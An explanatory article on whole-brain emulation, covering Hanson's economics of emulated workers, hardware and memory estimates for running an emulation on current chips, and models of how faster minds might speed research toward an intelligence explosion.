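# Whole-brain emulation and the speed of economic transition: could fast-running digital minds shorten the road to an intelligence explosion?

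## What is a whole-brain emulation, and how could it shorten a transition?

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of one particular human brain, accurate enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one. Science fiction has long used the idea, usually calling it "uploading", and there is a smaller body of serious work on it in neuroscience, philosophy and economics. It matters economically because a working emulation would be a skilled worker in the form of software, which people could copy, store and run on faster machines. If such workers were cheap, decades of ordinary progress might fit into a few years or months, including the progress that leads to machines cleverer than any human.

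Most of the economic argument comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who has written about the subject since 1994. Hanson told the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that he was "the first and mostly the only person" to analyse the social consequences with care. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether his assumptions hold.

### Porting a brain

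The standard definition comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report that grew out of an Oxford workshop. A whole-brain emulation is a software model built from a detailed scan of a particular brain's structure. The model succeeds if it behaves essentially as the original brain did. Sandberg and Bostrom borrow the word "emulation" from computing. A simulation need only match a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results.

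Hanson explained emulation to Horgan with the example of someone who wants to use an old program on a new computer. They could watch the program at work, guess how it works, and write a similar one. Or they could write an emulator, software that makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program on it unchanged. Whoever writes the emulator has to know the old computer well but doesn't need to know anything about the program. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared this to "porting" software from one platform to another, and proposed doing the same with minds.

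In a brain, the counterparts of the old computer's components are small units such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Each unit has an internal state and a limited number of ways to affect its neighbours. Researchers would need a model of how each kind of unit changes state in response to signals, and a scan of the particular brain that records its units, their states and their connections. Running the combined model should reproduce the person's memories, habits and professional skills, even though nobody programmed them in or knows how the brain produces them. Hanson therefore lists only three missing technologies: cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, and signal models for every type of brain cell. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he guessed that the cell models would take longest.

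The analogy makes neuroscience look further along than it is. Someone writing an emulator can look up how the old processor works, because people designed it, and they designed it so that the exact voltages don't matter as long as the bits are right. Sandberg and Bostrom call this property scale separation, meaning that small-scale details can vary without changing what happens at a larger scale. Nobody knows whether the brain has a cut-off below which the details stop mattering, or where it would be, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible without one. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants placed the cut-off somewhere between a network of individually firing neurons and a model that also tracks chemical concentrations inside parts of each cell. The builders would also need some understanding of the brain as a whole to know which data to collect and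 how to tell whether the emulation works.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that can do all the tasks of some human job from one that has experiences, and from one that is the same person as the original. Wages and growth depend on whether emulations can do the job, so for economic purposes it is not necessary to settle whether they are conscious.

The other route to machine intelligence is to build a mind that is not a copy of anyone's. In 1994, Hanson was thinking of programs that people write by hand, and he thought emulation might come first because designing intelligence could be one of the hardest design tasks there is. Engineers now mostly train AI systems instead, using a procedure that adjusts the numbers in an artificial network until its outputs fit the data. Like emulation, training can produce working software that its makers do not fully understand, so emulation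 no longer has that advantage, and AI has advanced much faster than emulation. An emulation would still differ from a trained system in starting out with a particular adult's knowledge and motives rather than whatever training produced.

### Copies, speeds and saved states

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, shortens "emulation" to "em", and the word has stuck as a name for an emulated human mind, especially one that works for pay. Three properties set an em apart from a human employee:

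- **Copying** turns one trained worker into many, each ready to start at once, without the two decades or so that it takes to raise and educate a person.
- **Adjustable speed** lets an em think faster or slower than a human, depending on how much hardware someone pays for.
- **Saved states** let an em or its owner store a mind as it is at one moment and restart it later, either after an accident or to put the same fresh worker on a task again and again.

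In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson supposes that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. He offers no costing for these round guesses, but the pattern is familiar from other software, where nearly all the expense is in the first working version.

Hanson also expects copying to push wages down to subsistence, the lowest wage that covers a worker's upkeep. As long as a job pays more than an em's upkeep, someone can profit by making another em to do it. An em would mainly need hardware, energy, cooling and space instead of food and shelter, and Hanson thinks a wage that just covered those needs would be far too low for a human to live on.

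An em's speed-up factor is subjective time (the time it experiences) divided by calendar time (the time ordinary clocks measure). A real-time emulation, which runs at the speed of a biological brain, has a factor of 1. Hanson's typical em has a factor of 1,000, so it finishes five subjective years of work in about 44 hours of calendar time.

### Doubling times

Economists usually quote growth as a percentage per year, which becomes awkward when growth is very fast. Doubling time, the calendar time an economy takes to double its output, is easier to handle. If *g* is the continuous growth rate, then

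doubling time = ln 2 / *g*

and an economy that grows by a fraction *r* each year has *g* = ln(1 + *r*). For 4 percent a year, *g* is 0.0392 and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.0392, or 17.7 years. For 45 percent it is just under 1.9 years. An economy that doubles every month goes through twelve doublings in a year and ends it 4,096 times as large.

| Growth per year | Growth per month | Doubling time | Time to grow 4,096-fold |
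|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.33% | 17.7 years | 212 years |
| 45% | 3.1% | 1.9 years | 22 years |
| 409,500% | 100% | 1 month | 1 year |

The last column is probably the most useful. A year of monthly doubling produces about as much growth as two centuries at 4 percent. The doubling times differ by a factor of 212, but compounding makes the annual percentages differ by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

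The same growth could feel like stagnation to the ems producing it. At a speed-up factor of 1,000, a calendar month lasts about 83 subjective years, so an economy that doubles every month grows by less than 1 percent per subjective year. Hanson made a similar point in 1994, writing that the world would seem sluggish to fast uploads and interest rates would seem low.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

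Writers on this subject use "singularity" to mean at least three different events, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

The oldest of these ideas is the intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine than people can, which could then design an even better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. More recently, *Three types of intelligence explosion* divides this loop by whether the machines improve software, chip technology or chip production.

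The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separates Good's loop from a speed explosion, in which minds become faster without becoming cleverer. Suppose that machine designers of human ability need two years of their own time to double the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run on the faster computers, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

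2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In this calculation, speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers notes that physical limits would stop the process well before then. The calculation also assumes that only the designers' thinking speed limits how fast chips can be designed. The distinction between speed and intelligence matters a great deal for ems, because an em running at 1,000 times human speed is still no cleverer than the person whose brain it copies.

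Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its second meaning. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) describes the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded", so people living before it can say little about what comes after. Hanson clearly disagrees, at least for a world whose inhabitants still have human minds, since he has written a long book of predictions about ems. Vinge put minds that are merely fast in a lesser class, "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight.

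Hanson uses "singularity" in an economic sense. In the IEEE Spectrum article, it means a sudden jump from one growth mode to a faster one, where a growth mode is a long period in which the world economy grows at a roughly constant exponential rate. He puts the doubling time at about 900 years under farming and 15 years under industry, and expects the economy to double every week to month in the next mode. His own figures suggest slower growth, since he says past jumps multiplied the growth rate by 60 to 250, which would cut a 15-year doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Machines that do most mental work about as well as people do would be enough for this kind of singularity, so it doesn't require a superhuman mind.

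In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people mix such ideas together. He listed Good's and Vinge's meanings and a third, associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in which technology accelerates along smooth, predictable curves. He thought that the modest versions of the three support one another but the strong versions conflict, since someone who holds that the future beyond a certain point is unknowable cannot also predict it from a curve. His list omits Hanson's meaning, which fits poorly with Kurzweil's because it has growth holding steady for centuries and then jumping.

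### From emulation to superhuman AI

The idea that emulation could bring an intelligence explosion closer combines Hanson's economics with Good's loop. It needs five claims to hold:

1. **Emulation works.** Some level of detail exists at which a scan and a set of cell models reproduce a person well enough to do that person's job.
2. **Emulations run fast and cheaply.** The hardware for a speed-up factor well above 1 costs less than the em's work is worth.
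3. **Copies multiply.** People or ems keep making copies for as long as a copy can pay for itself, and neither law nor reluctance stops them.
4. **Output and research accelerate.** Here speed and numbers do different jobs. Hanson writes that running ems faster "should not much increase growth", and he attributes most of the economic acceleration to factories that can turn out workers as quickly as they turn out machines. Rapid economic growth could therefore survive the failure of the claim about speed. Research that depends on one long chain of thought could not be hurried in the same way by adding more researchers.
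5. **Superhuman AI follows sooner by the calendar.** It might still be a long wait for the ems, since the year or two that Hanson allows for their era is one or two thousand years of life at his typical speed. Chalmers thinks it conservative to allow decades for the step from human-level AI to something more intelligent than any human. Thirty years of research at a speed-up factor of 1,000 would take eleven days, if research needed nothing but thinking.

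## How fast could an emulated mind run, and at what cost?

The economic case for emulation holds only if the hardware for fast ems costs less than their work is worth. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be proportional to its speed between about a millionth and about a million times human speed, and perhaps beyond that range. If so, a thousand ems at human speed would cost the same as one em at 1,000 times human speed. On current data-centre chips, cost seems to be proportional to speed over a far narrower range. Slowing an em down saves almost nothing because its memory still fills the same chips, and the time chips need to exchange signals soon limits how much it can be sped up.

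### Why speed should cost in proportion

A brain has about 86 billion neurons working at once, but each usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react. In that time an ordinary processor gets through tens of millions of steps, so it can simulate many neurons by taking them in turn. Suppose each processor handles a million neurons. With twice as many processors, each handling half a million, every round of updates takes half as long, so the emulated mind thinks twice as fast at twice the cost.

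This only works if the processors spend little time waiting for one another. Sandberg and Bostrom's report for the Future of Humanity Institute describes a simulation of 22 million neurons on an IBM supercomputer that nearly met this condition. Its speed rose in line with the number of processors up to 4,096, but at 8,192 the overhead had reached 23 percent. They call communication between processors a major bottleneck, because each neuron connects to thousands of others, many of them on other processors.

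### The top cheap speed

Hanson's "top cheap" speed is the highest speed at which the cost of running an emulated mind is still nearly proportional to its speed. Beyond that, running it 1 percent faster raises the cost by more than 1 percent. In *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, he estimates the top cheap speed from how much faster electronics could send a neuron's signals and compute when the neuron should fire.

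Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second. Signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, or 150 million metres per second:

150,000,000 / 120 = 1.25 million

150,000,000 / 0.5 = 300 million

Hanson puts the maximum speed-up at one million to 300 million if signal delay is the limit. The lower figure is safer, because the fastest fibres gain least from the switch to electronics and the rest of the brain has to stay in sync with them. Both figures assume hardware the size of a brain, and the maximum speed is inversely proportional to the hardware's width. A data hall 150 metres across is about a thousand times as wide as a brain, which reduces the lower figure to roughly 1,250.

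The fastest known circuits switch in about one and a half trillionths of a second, some ten billion times faster than a neuron reacts. If a program could compute one neuron firing in 10,000 of those cycles, the em would run a million times faster than a human. Hanson offers the 10,000 as an example and doesn't derive it, though he points out that quite complex parallel programs fit into that many cycles. He adds that energy and cooling must be cheap enough to make the fastest circuits worth using. On an ordinary processor, which runs at around two billion cycles per second, 10,000 cycles take five microseconds, and the speed-up falls from a million to 4,000.

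### The slowest useful speed

Slow ems run into a different limit, which Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains with two ems called Anna and Ben. Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, so she needs about twice as much computing power. But she needs no more memory than he does, because both of them have a whole brain to store. If *m* is the hourly cost of an em's memory, *c* the hourly cost of computing at human speed, and *s* the speed-up factor, then

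cost per calendar hour = *m* + *c* × *s*

Halving the speed nearly halves the total cost while computing makes up almost all of it, but saves very little once memory does. The slowest speed worth using is therefore around *s* = *m* / *c*, where the two costs are equal.

Using 2015 prices and brain estimates, Hanson put this speed between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. At the middle estimate, an em running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

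The calculation assumes that the ratio of memory prices to computing prices will stay roughly constant, and Grace noted that the two had been falling at similar rates. This assumption looks doubtful for the fast memory in large computers. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) compares Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with El Capitan, a current American supercomputer. Processing power grew about 42,400-fold between the two machines, but memory capacity grew only 540-fold. If memory keeps falling behind, *m* / *c* rises and running slowly saves less.

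### Distance and body size

Signal delay would also limit how far apart fast ems could be when they interact. People react in about a tenth of a second, so an em at 1,000 times human speed reacts in a tenth of a millisecond. Light can make a 30-kilometre round trip in that time, so Hanson says ems at this speed need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. At other speeds, the maximum distance is 15,000 kilometres divided by the speed-up factor.

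A mind that thinks faster would also need a smaller body to control naturally, because small limbs move back and forth faster than large ones. In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagined an upload 7 millimetres tall, with a body that moves about 260 times faster than ours and a brain sped up to match.

| Speed-up factor | Greatest distance for an easy conversation | Matching body height |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,500 km | 18 cm |
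| 260 | 58 km | 7 mm |
| 1,000 | 15 km | 1.8 mm |
| 1,000,000 | 15 m | 0.002 mm |

The body limit matters only for ems that handle physical objects, and Hanson expects most ems to work in virtual offices. The distance limit affects any em that has to talk to others.

The 7-millimetre upload also shows how heavily the early estimates relied on assumptions. Its brain would draw about 16 watts, enough to make it glow in air, so Hanson suggested that such uploads might live underwater to keep cool. He assumed that a brain model needs 10^15 instructions per second at human speed and 10^15 bits of fast memory, and that it runs on nanomechanical computers, which nobody has built. Running at 260 times human speed on 16 watts would require about 1.6 × 10^16 instructions per joule. An Nvidia H100, a chip that data centres use for AI, performs about 10^11 arithmetic operations per joule, so the upload's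 brain would have to be more than a hundred thousand times as efficient.

### What one emulation needs

The computing power a brain model needs depends mostly on how much biological detail it has to include. AI Impacts (2015) lists Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for three levels of detail, in FLOPS (arithmetic operations per second). A network of simple spiking neurons needs 10^18, a model of the cells' electrical behaviour needs 10^22, and one that also follows the chemicals inside the cells needs 10^25. Sandberg and Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach these levels in 2019, 2033 and 2044. The largest machines passed 10^18 in the early 2020s, only a few years later than forecast. The larger uncertainty, which remains, is how much biological detail a model needs. Across all the levels Sandberg and Bostrom considered, the estimates ran from 10^15 to 10^30.

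Sandberg and Bostrom also expected even early emulations to run close to real time. Most brain simulations at the time ran a hundred to a thousand times slower than biology, which they attributed to researchers' habit of choosing models big enough to fill whatever computer they had. Researchers still choose models this way. The *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), by Lu and colleagues, simulates 86 billion very simple neurons on 14,012 graphics chips. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), one second of brain activity takes 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fire seven times a second on average. At 30 firings a second, the slowdown is nearly 119-fold, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The model has 47.8 trillion synapses, less than a third of the number a human brain is thought to have. Memory size determined how many neurons fitted on each chip, and the bottlenecks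 were memory and communication rather than arithmetic.

For a more realistic model, Zanichelli and colleagues split each neuron into five electrical compartments and let each synapse strengthen or weaken briefly after use. They call this model only moderately complex. It leaves out long-term learning, so the emulation could not form new memories, which would seriously limit its usefulness as a worker.

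The most detailed attempt to estimate a chip count from this model is *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* by djbinder (2026), a pseudonymous user of the online forum LessWrong. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, helped with the writing and wrote most of the appendices, which contain most of the hardware arithmetic. The calculations broadly follow from their inputs, but several inputs are guesses.

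Updating 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times per second of brain time takes 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second, 98 percent of them for synapses. An H100 chip can do only about 67 trillion operations per second of the kind that brain models need, because its fastest circuits are built for a different kind of mathematics. The arithmetic alone would therefore occupy 209,000 chips. Moving the data would take about nine million, because reading 16 bytes for every synapse at every update means reading 27 exabytes (27 billion gigabytes) per second, and each chip can read 3 terabytes per second.

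Most of this work is unnecessary, though, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so at nearly every update nothing has happened at the synapse. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a signal arrives. In theory this cuts the work on synapses several hundredfold, and djbinder expects the whole simulation to take 10 to 50 times less work in practice. Storing numbers less precisely roughly doubles the speed again. Adding long-term learning offsets part of the gain because it doubles both the arithmetic and the memory per synapse.

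| What sets the number of chips | H100s before savings, without long-term learning | H100s after savings, with long-term learning |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 209,000 | about 5,000 |
| Moving data | about 9,000,000 | no longer the limit |
| Holding the synapses in memory | 34,000 | about 40,000 |

Memory capacity is the remaining limit. A synapse takes up memory whether or not it is active, and storing 3.5 petabytes of synapses takes about 40,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The analysis gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing capacity of one H100), with 20,000 as the central figure. The figures below 40,000 depend on deleting the weakest synapses, and nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after that. The total could also exceed 40,000, because the memory grows to about 4.5 petabytes, or 56,000 chips, if the learning machinery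 needs full precision.

The event-driven saving is also unproven at this scale. Zanichelli and colleagues agree that it could cut the computing by orders of magnitude, but they warn that the saving can shrink in large, densely connected networks with many signals in transit, and that few current software tools support the event-driven approach. Even so, El Capitan, one of the largest computers in the world, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and performs 1.74 × 10^18 operations per second, so in theory it could hold a single emulation and run it somewhat faster than real time.

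Special-purpose hardware might do better, and Hanson assumes ems would run on it. The Hala Point system at Sandia National Laboratories, which implements simplified neurons directly in its chips, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 such systems would have as many neurons as a human brain, but matching its synapse count would take more than 1,300.

### The speed limit on current chips

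At human speed, the simulation has 100 microseconds for each round of updates. With 20,000 chips, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons, and the arithmetic takes it about 11 microseconds per round. At five times human speed, each round must finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for the chips to communicate. At ten times human speed, it must finish in 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the arithmetic. The practical limit in this analysis is therefore about five times human speed.

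Hanson's rule suggests speeding up an emulation by buying more chips and giving each one fewer neurons. This reduces the time spent on arithmetic, but not the time signals take to travel between chips. At a hundred times human speed, each round of the simulation lasts one microsecond, which is about how long a single round trip over the network takes.

This second limit is probably too strict, because it assumes that every chip waits for every other chip in every round. Even the fastest nerve fibres need most of a millisecond to carry a signal ten centimetres, so chips that simulate distant parts of the brain could exchange signals much less often. Only neurons close to each other need to exchange signals every round, and they could be placed on the same chip or on neighbouring ones. A careful layout might raise the limit to several hundred times human speed. But this estimate assumes an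 ideal machine, and the largest simulation of simple neurons still runs at least 65 times slower than a brain.

### Copies or speed

Suppose a company owns a million H100-equivalents and wants to divide them among ems. On the central estimates, an em's memory fills 20,000 chips at any speed, while its arithmetic needs about 5,000 chips for each multiple of human speed. The number of chips per em is whichever is larger:

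20,000 or 5,000 × *s*

| Speed-up factor | Ems if cost were purely proportional | Ems with the memory limit | Total subjective years per calendar year, with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 50 | 5 |
| 1 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| 20 | 10 | 10, if the network keeps up | 200 |
| 200 | 1 | 0 on present networks | 0 |

Under the proportional rule, the company would get 200 subjective years of thought per calendar year from every row, and could choose freely between copies and speed. With the memory limit, it can't run more than 50 ems, however slow they are. An em at human speed uses only a quarter of its chips' arithmetic capacity, so the company might as well run it four times as fast. Above four times human speed, the company can trade copies for speed as Hanson describes, until communication limits the speed.

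Very slow ems could move to cheaper storage. At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing the two petabytes in the central estimate costs $40,000 a month, whereas renting 20,000 H100s at $2 an hour each costs $40,000 an hour. If we ignore the cost of moving data, Grace's formula then gives a slowest useful speed of about 1/180 of human speed, which is several thousand times faster than the top of Hanson's 2015 range. Buying disks instead of renting storage would lower the slowest useful speed, but probably not by enough to reach Hanson's range.

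Where cost is proportional to speed, the choice between more copies and faster ones depends on the job. Hanson expects managers and programmers to run fast, because one fast mind can keep track of tasks that several slower ones would have to coordinate by talking. He expects slower emulations to each take on fewer tasks and do them better. He also expects speeds to cluster at a few standard levels, each about eight times as fast as the one below. No estimate for current chips comes near the speed he considers typical, 1,000 times that of a human.

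### How many emulations the world could run

The LessWrong analysis takes world computing capacity from the AI 2027 forecast, which projects about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. At 20,000 H100-equivalents per em, the 2026 capacity could run 2,000 ems if the world used its AI chips for nothing else, or 1,000 to 4,000 across the range of estimates for a single em. One percent of the chips would run 20 ems. Even at five times human speed, 2,000 ems would do only as much thinking as 10,000 people, so an economy of ems would need vastly more hardware or ems that each need much less of it.

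The cost is just as far from Hanson's scenario. At $40,000 per calendar hour, an hour of an em's thought costs $40,000 at human speed and $8,000 at five times human speed. In the analysis, a senior knowledge worker costs $200 an hour, which makes the em 40 to 200 times as expensive. Hardware prices would have to halve five to eight times to close that gap, not counting the cost of scanning a person or building the model.

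That may take longer than the history of computing power suggests, because memory makes up most of the cost of these ems. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has tripled every two years, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Memory and link speeds matter more for fast ems than for cheap ones, but memory capacity has lagged behind processing speed in much the same way.

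A simpler model of the brain would help more. In a 2020 report for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, Joe Carlsmith asked how much computing would be enough to match the brain's performance at tasks. His central estimate was about 10^15 operations per second, which about 15 H100s could supply. That is several hundred times less than the detailed emulation needs even after all the savings. However, matching the brain's performance need not involve copying a particular person. An em has to keep one person's knowledge and skills, and if those depend on the details of most of that person's synapses, it would still need as much memory even if the simpler model required very little arithmetic.

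## Would faster minds make technology improve faster?

Faster minds would probably make technology improve faster, but by much less than their speed-up factor wherever research has to wait for experiments or factories. The best-known argument for runaway acceleration assumes that only thinking time limits progress. This is a poor assumption for computer chips, whose factories take years to build, but a better one for software, which is why most recent work on the question looks at software. Estimates for software fall on both sides of the threshold between acceleration and slowdown, and nearly all of them concern AI rather than emulation.

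### Doubling every two subjective years

In November 1996, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. Hanson had pointed out that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter minds would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky replied that faster thinking alone would overcome any such difficulty. Computing power was doubling every two years under human designers. Once the designers ran on computers, he argued, it would double every two subjective years, so each doubling would take half as much calendar time as the last, and computing power would reach infinity after four calendar years.

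This is the series behind the speed explosion that Chalmers describes. After *n* doublings, the designers think 2^n times as fast as people, and 4/2^n calendar years remain until the four-year point, when their speed would become infinite. The tenth doubling takes about 1.4 days and leaves them 1,024 times as fast as people, with another 1.4 days remaining.

Chalmers credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, and so does the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. But the equations that Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, wrote down add more researchers instead of speeding them up. In his model, *c* is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is the yearly spending on machine researchers:

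d*c*/d*t* = *R* *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* *c*

The second equation means that a community twice as large halves the price of computing in half the time. Solomonoff assumed that the price initially halved every four years, which makes *A* equal to 0.173. If a year's spending, at the starting price, buys machines equal to a tenth of the community (*R* = 0.1), the community becomes infinitely large after about 11 years. Cutting that spending to a tenth lengthens the wait to only about 21 years.

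Most of the growth comes very late. With *R* = 0.1, the community takes more than five years to double and reaches a hundred times its original size only about six weeks before the infinity. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually show where the equations stop being valid, and he limited his claim to growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

### Tools, difficulty and waiting

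Yudkowsky arrives at four years by assuming that minds running on the new hardware do all the research, that each doubling of computing speed is no harder than the last, and that physical processes never delay the work.

Hanson answered that computing power is not the same as smartness, and that the claim about two subjective years needed a more detailed argument. Another subscriber, William Kitchen, pointed out that human chip designers already used circuit simulators, layout tools and compilers, all of which improved with each generation of computers. The number of designers had also grown considerably. The two-year doubling therefore depended on a growing research effort, and a fixed team of designers would have taken longer. Kitchen expected machine designers to shorten the doubling time, but he thought the shorter time would then stay roughly constant. According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky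 later dropped the argument from hardware trends.

Rising difficulty is easy to add to the series. If each doubling needs *d* times as much research as the one before, while the researchers become twice as fast, the gaps are 2, 2 × (*d*/2), 2 × (*d*/2)² and so on. For *d* below 2 they add up to

4 / (2 − *d*) years

With *d* = 1 this gives Yudkowsky's four years, and with *d* = 1.5 it gives eight. At *d* = 2 every doubling takes two years because the extra speed just offsets the extra difficulty. At *d* = 3 successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 years. So Hanson's original objection was sound, but the explosion fails only if the difficulty at least doubles each time.

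For chips, it seems to have risen much more slowly than that. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) cite an estimate that the price of computing has halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, or about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Those figures would put *d* at only 1.10 to 1.15. Eth and Davidson think they may be somewhat too favourable, because experience and larger scale also made factories cheaper to run. Much of the spending also went on experiments, which faster thinking would not replace.

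Waiting does more damage to the argument. Let *f* be the share of research time, measured at human speed, that experiments and factories take up, and let *s* be the researchers' speed-up factor. Research as a whole then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it for programs that can only partly be sped up. With *f* = 0.1 and *s* = 1,000, it gives 1 / (0.1 + 0.0009), or 9.9, so researchers who think a thousand times as fast get less than ten times as much done.

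| Share of research time spent waiting | Gain at 5 times human speed | Gain at 1,000 times human speed | Gain at unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 4.8 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 5.0 | 500 | 1,000 |

An em at five times human speed, roughly the practical limit on current chips, loses fairly little by waiting. At 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson considers typical, waiting almost entirely determines how fast the work goes. The formula assumes that thinking and waiting alternate and that *f* stays constant. But researchers with plenty of time to think could choose better experiments, run several at once, or work on something else while they wait, all of which would reduce *f*. Nobody has a good measurement of *f* for chip design, let alone of how far very fast researchers could reduce it.

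Suppose that a tenth of each two-year design cycle is waiting. However fast the designers become, a cycle can't take less than 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. Successive doublings of computer speed then take 2, 1.1, 0.65 and 0.43 years, and later ones approach 0.2 years. This limit keeps computer speed from becoming infinite, but computers would still be about 4,000 times as fast after six years, compared with eight times as fast with human designers.

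Ord proves a general version of this result. He calls the time needed to go once round a feedback loop its generation time, and shows that growth can reach infinity only if the generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite total. The size of the improvement in each round matters little. Ord recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec found that the speed explosion doesn't require speed to double each round. It is enough for the *n*th generation of machines to be *n*² times as fast as the first, because the generation times then shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which has a finite sum, whereas 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the result if it is only *n* times as fast, does not. If generation times can't fall below some minimum, no improvement per round is large enough to produce an infinity, although growth can still be faster than exponential if each round multiplies capability by more than the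 last. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

### Shulman's loop

Ems could avoid waiting for a chip factory by improving the software that runs them. Carl Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, described this loop on the blog Overcoming Bias, while arguing that one emulation project could pull ahead of the rest. He starts from the point at which an em engineer costs less to run than a human engineer costs to hire. The project can then expand by copying its own engineers, who already know the design. Hardware, and no longer the supply of experts, limits how fast it can improve the software:

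d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

In this equation *s* stands for knowledge instead of speed, measured by the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving the emulation. *h* is the quantity of hardware, which Shulman holds fixed in the short run, and *e* is the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

Shulman didn't choose a formula for *e*(*s*), but he wrote that steady doubling would need a very specific function, different for each value of *h*. He thought improvement would become extremely slow with much less hardware, and that ten times more would cause "an immediate explosion of improvement in software".

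The simplest way to test the claim is to let *e* = *c* *s*^p, where *c* is a constant. Each doubling of knowledge then doubles efficiency *p* times. If the project starts with knowledge *s*₀, the solutions are:

- For *p* < 1, *s* = [*s*₀^(1−p) + (1 − *p*) *h* *c* *t*]^(1/(1−p)). Knowledge keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.
- For *p* = 1, *s* = *s*₀ exp(*h* *c* *t*). Knowledge doubles at regular intervals of ln 2 / (*h* *c*).
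- For *p* > 1, *s* = [*s*₀^(1−p) − (*p* − 1) *h* *c* *t*]^(−1/(p−1)). Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and knowledge becomes infinite at *t* = 1 / [(*p* − 1) *h* *c* *s*₀^(p−1)].

In all three solutions, *h* appears only multiplied by *t*, so a project with ten times as much hardware reaches each stage in a tenth of the time. This holds for any function *e*(*s*), because *h* is a constant that multiplies it. In the table, each project starts at a rate that would double its knowledge in a year if the rate stayed constant.

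| *p* | Growth in knowledge after one year | The same with ten times the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 20-fold |
| 1 | 2-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 1.5 | 2.3-fold (infinite after 2.9 years) | infinite after 15 weeks |

Taken literally, then, Shulman's claim is wrong. Knowledge doubles steadily only if *e* is proportional to *s*, whatever the value of *h*, and extra hardware can't turn steady doubling into an explosion in the mathematical sense. But most people would call it an explosion if a project's knowledge grew a thousandfold in a year instead of doubling, and perhaps that is all Shulman meant.

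Shulman's argument works better if people are still doing part of the research. With *H* human researchers, the equation becomes d*s*/d*t* = *H* + *h* *e*(*s*), and the growth rate of knowledge rises only when *p* multiplied by the ems' share of the research is greater than 1. Suppose that *p* is 1.5 and ems do 30 percent of the work. The product is 0.45, so the growth rate is falling. Ten times more hardware raises the ems' share to 81 percent and the product to 1.2, and the growth rate starts rising at once. More hardware can therefore have the effect Shulman described, but only if *p* is greater than 1. Even with the original hardware, the growth rate would eventually have started rising as the ems became more efficient.

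Shulman's figures for the available hardware look too high. He imagined a government handing over much of its country's server capacity, enough to run "many millions of copies" at human speed. On the LessWrong estimates, all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could hold about 2,000 detailed emulations. If each emulation needed 200 times less hardware, an hour of its thought would cost as much as an hour of a senior knowledge worker's time, and the same chips could hold 400,000. That is still far more than the few thousand people Shulman expected to build the first emulation, and all 400,000 could be copies of the best engineers.

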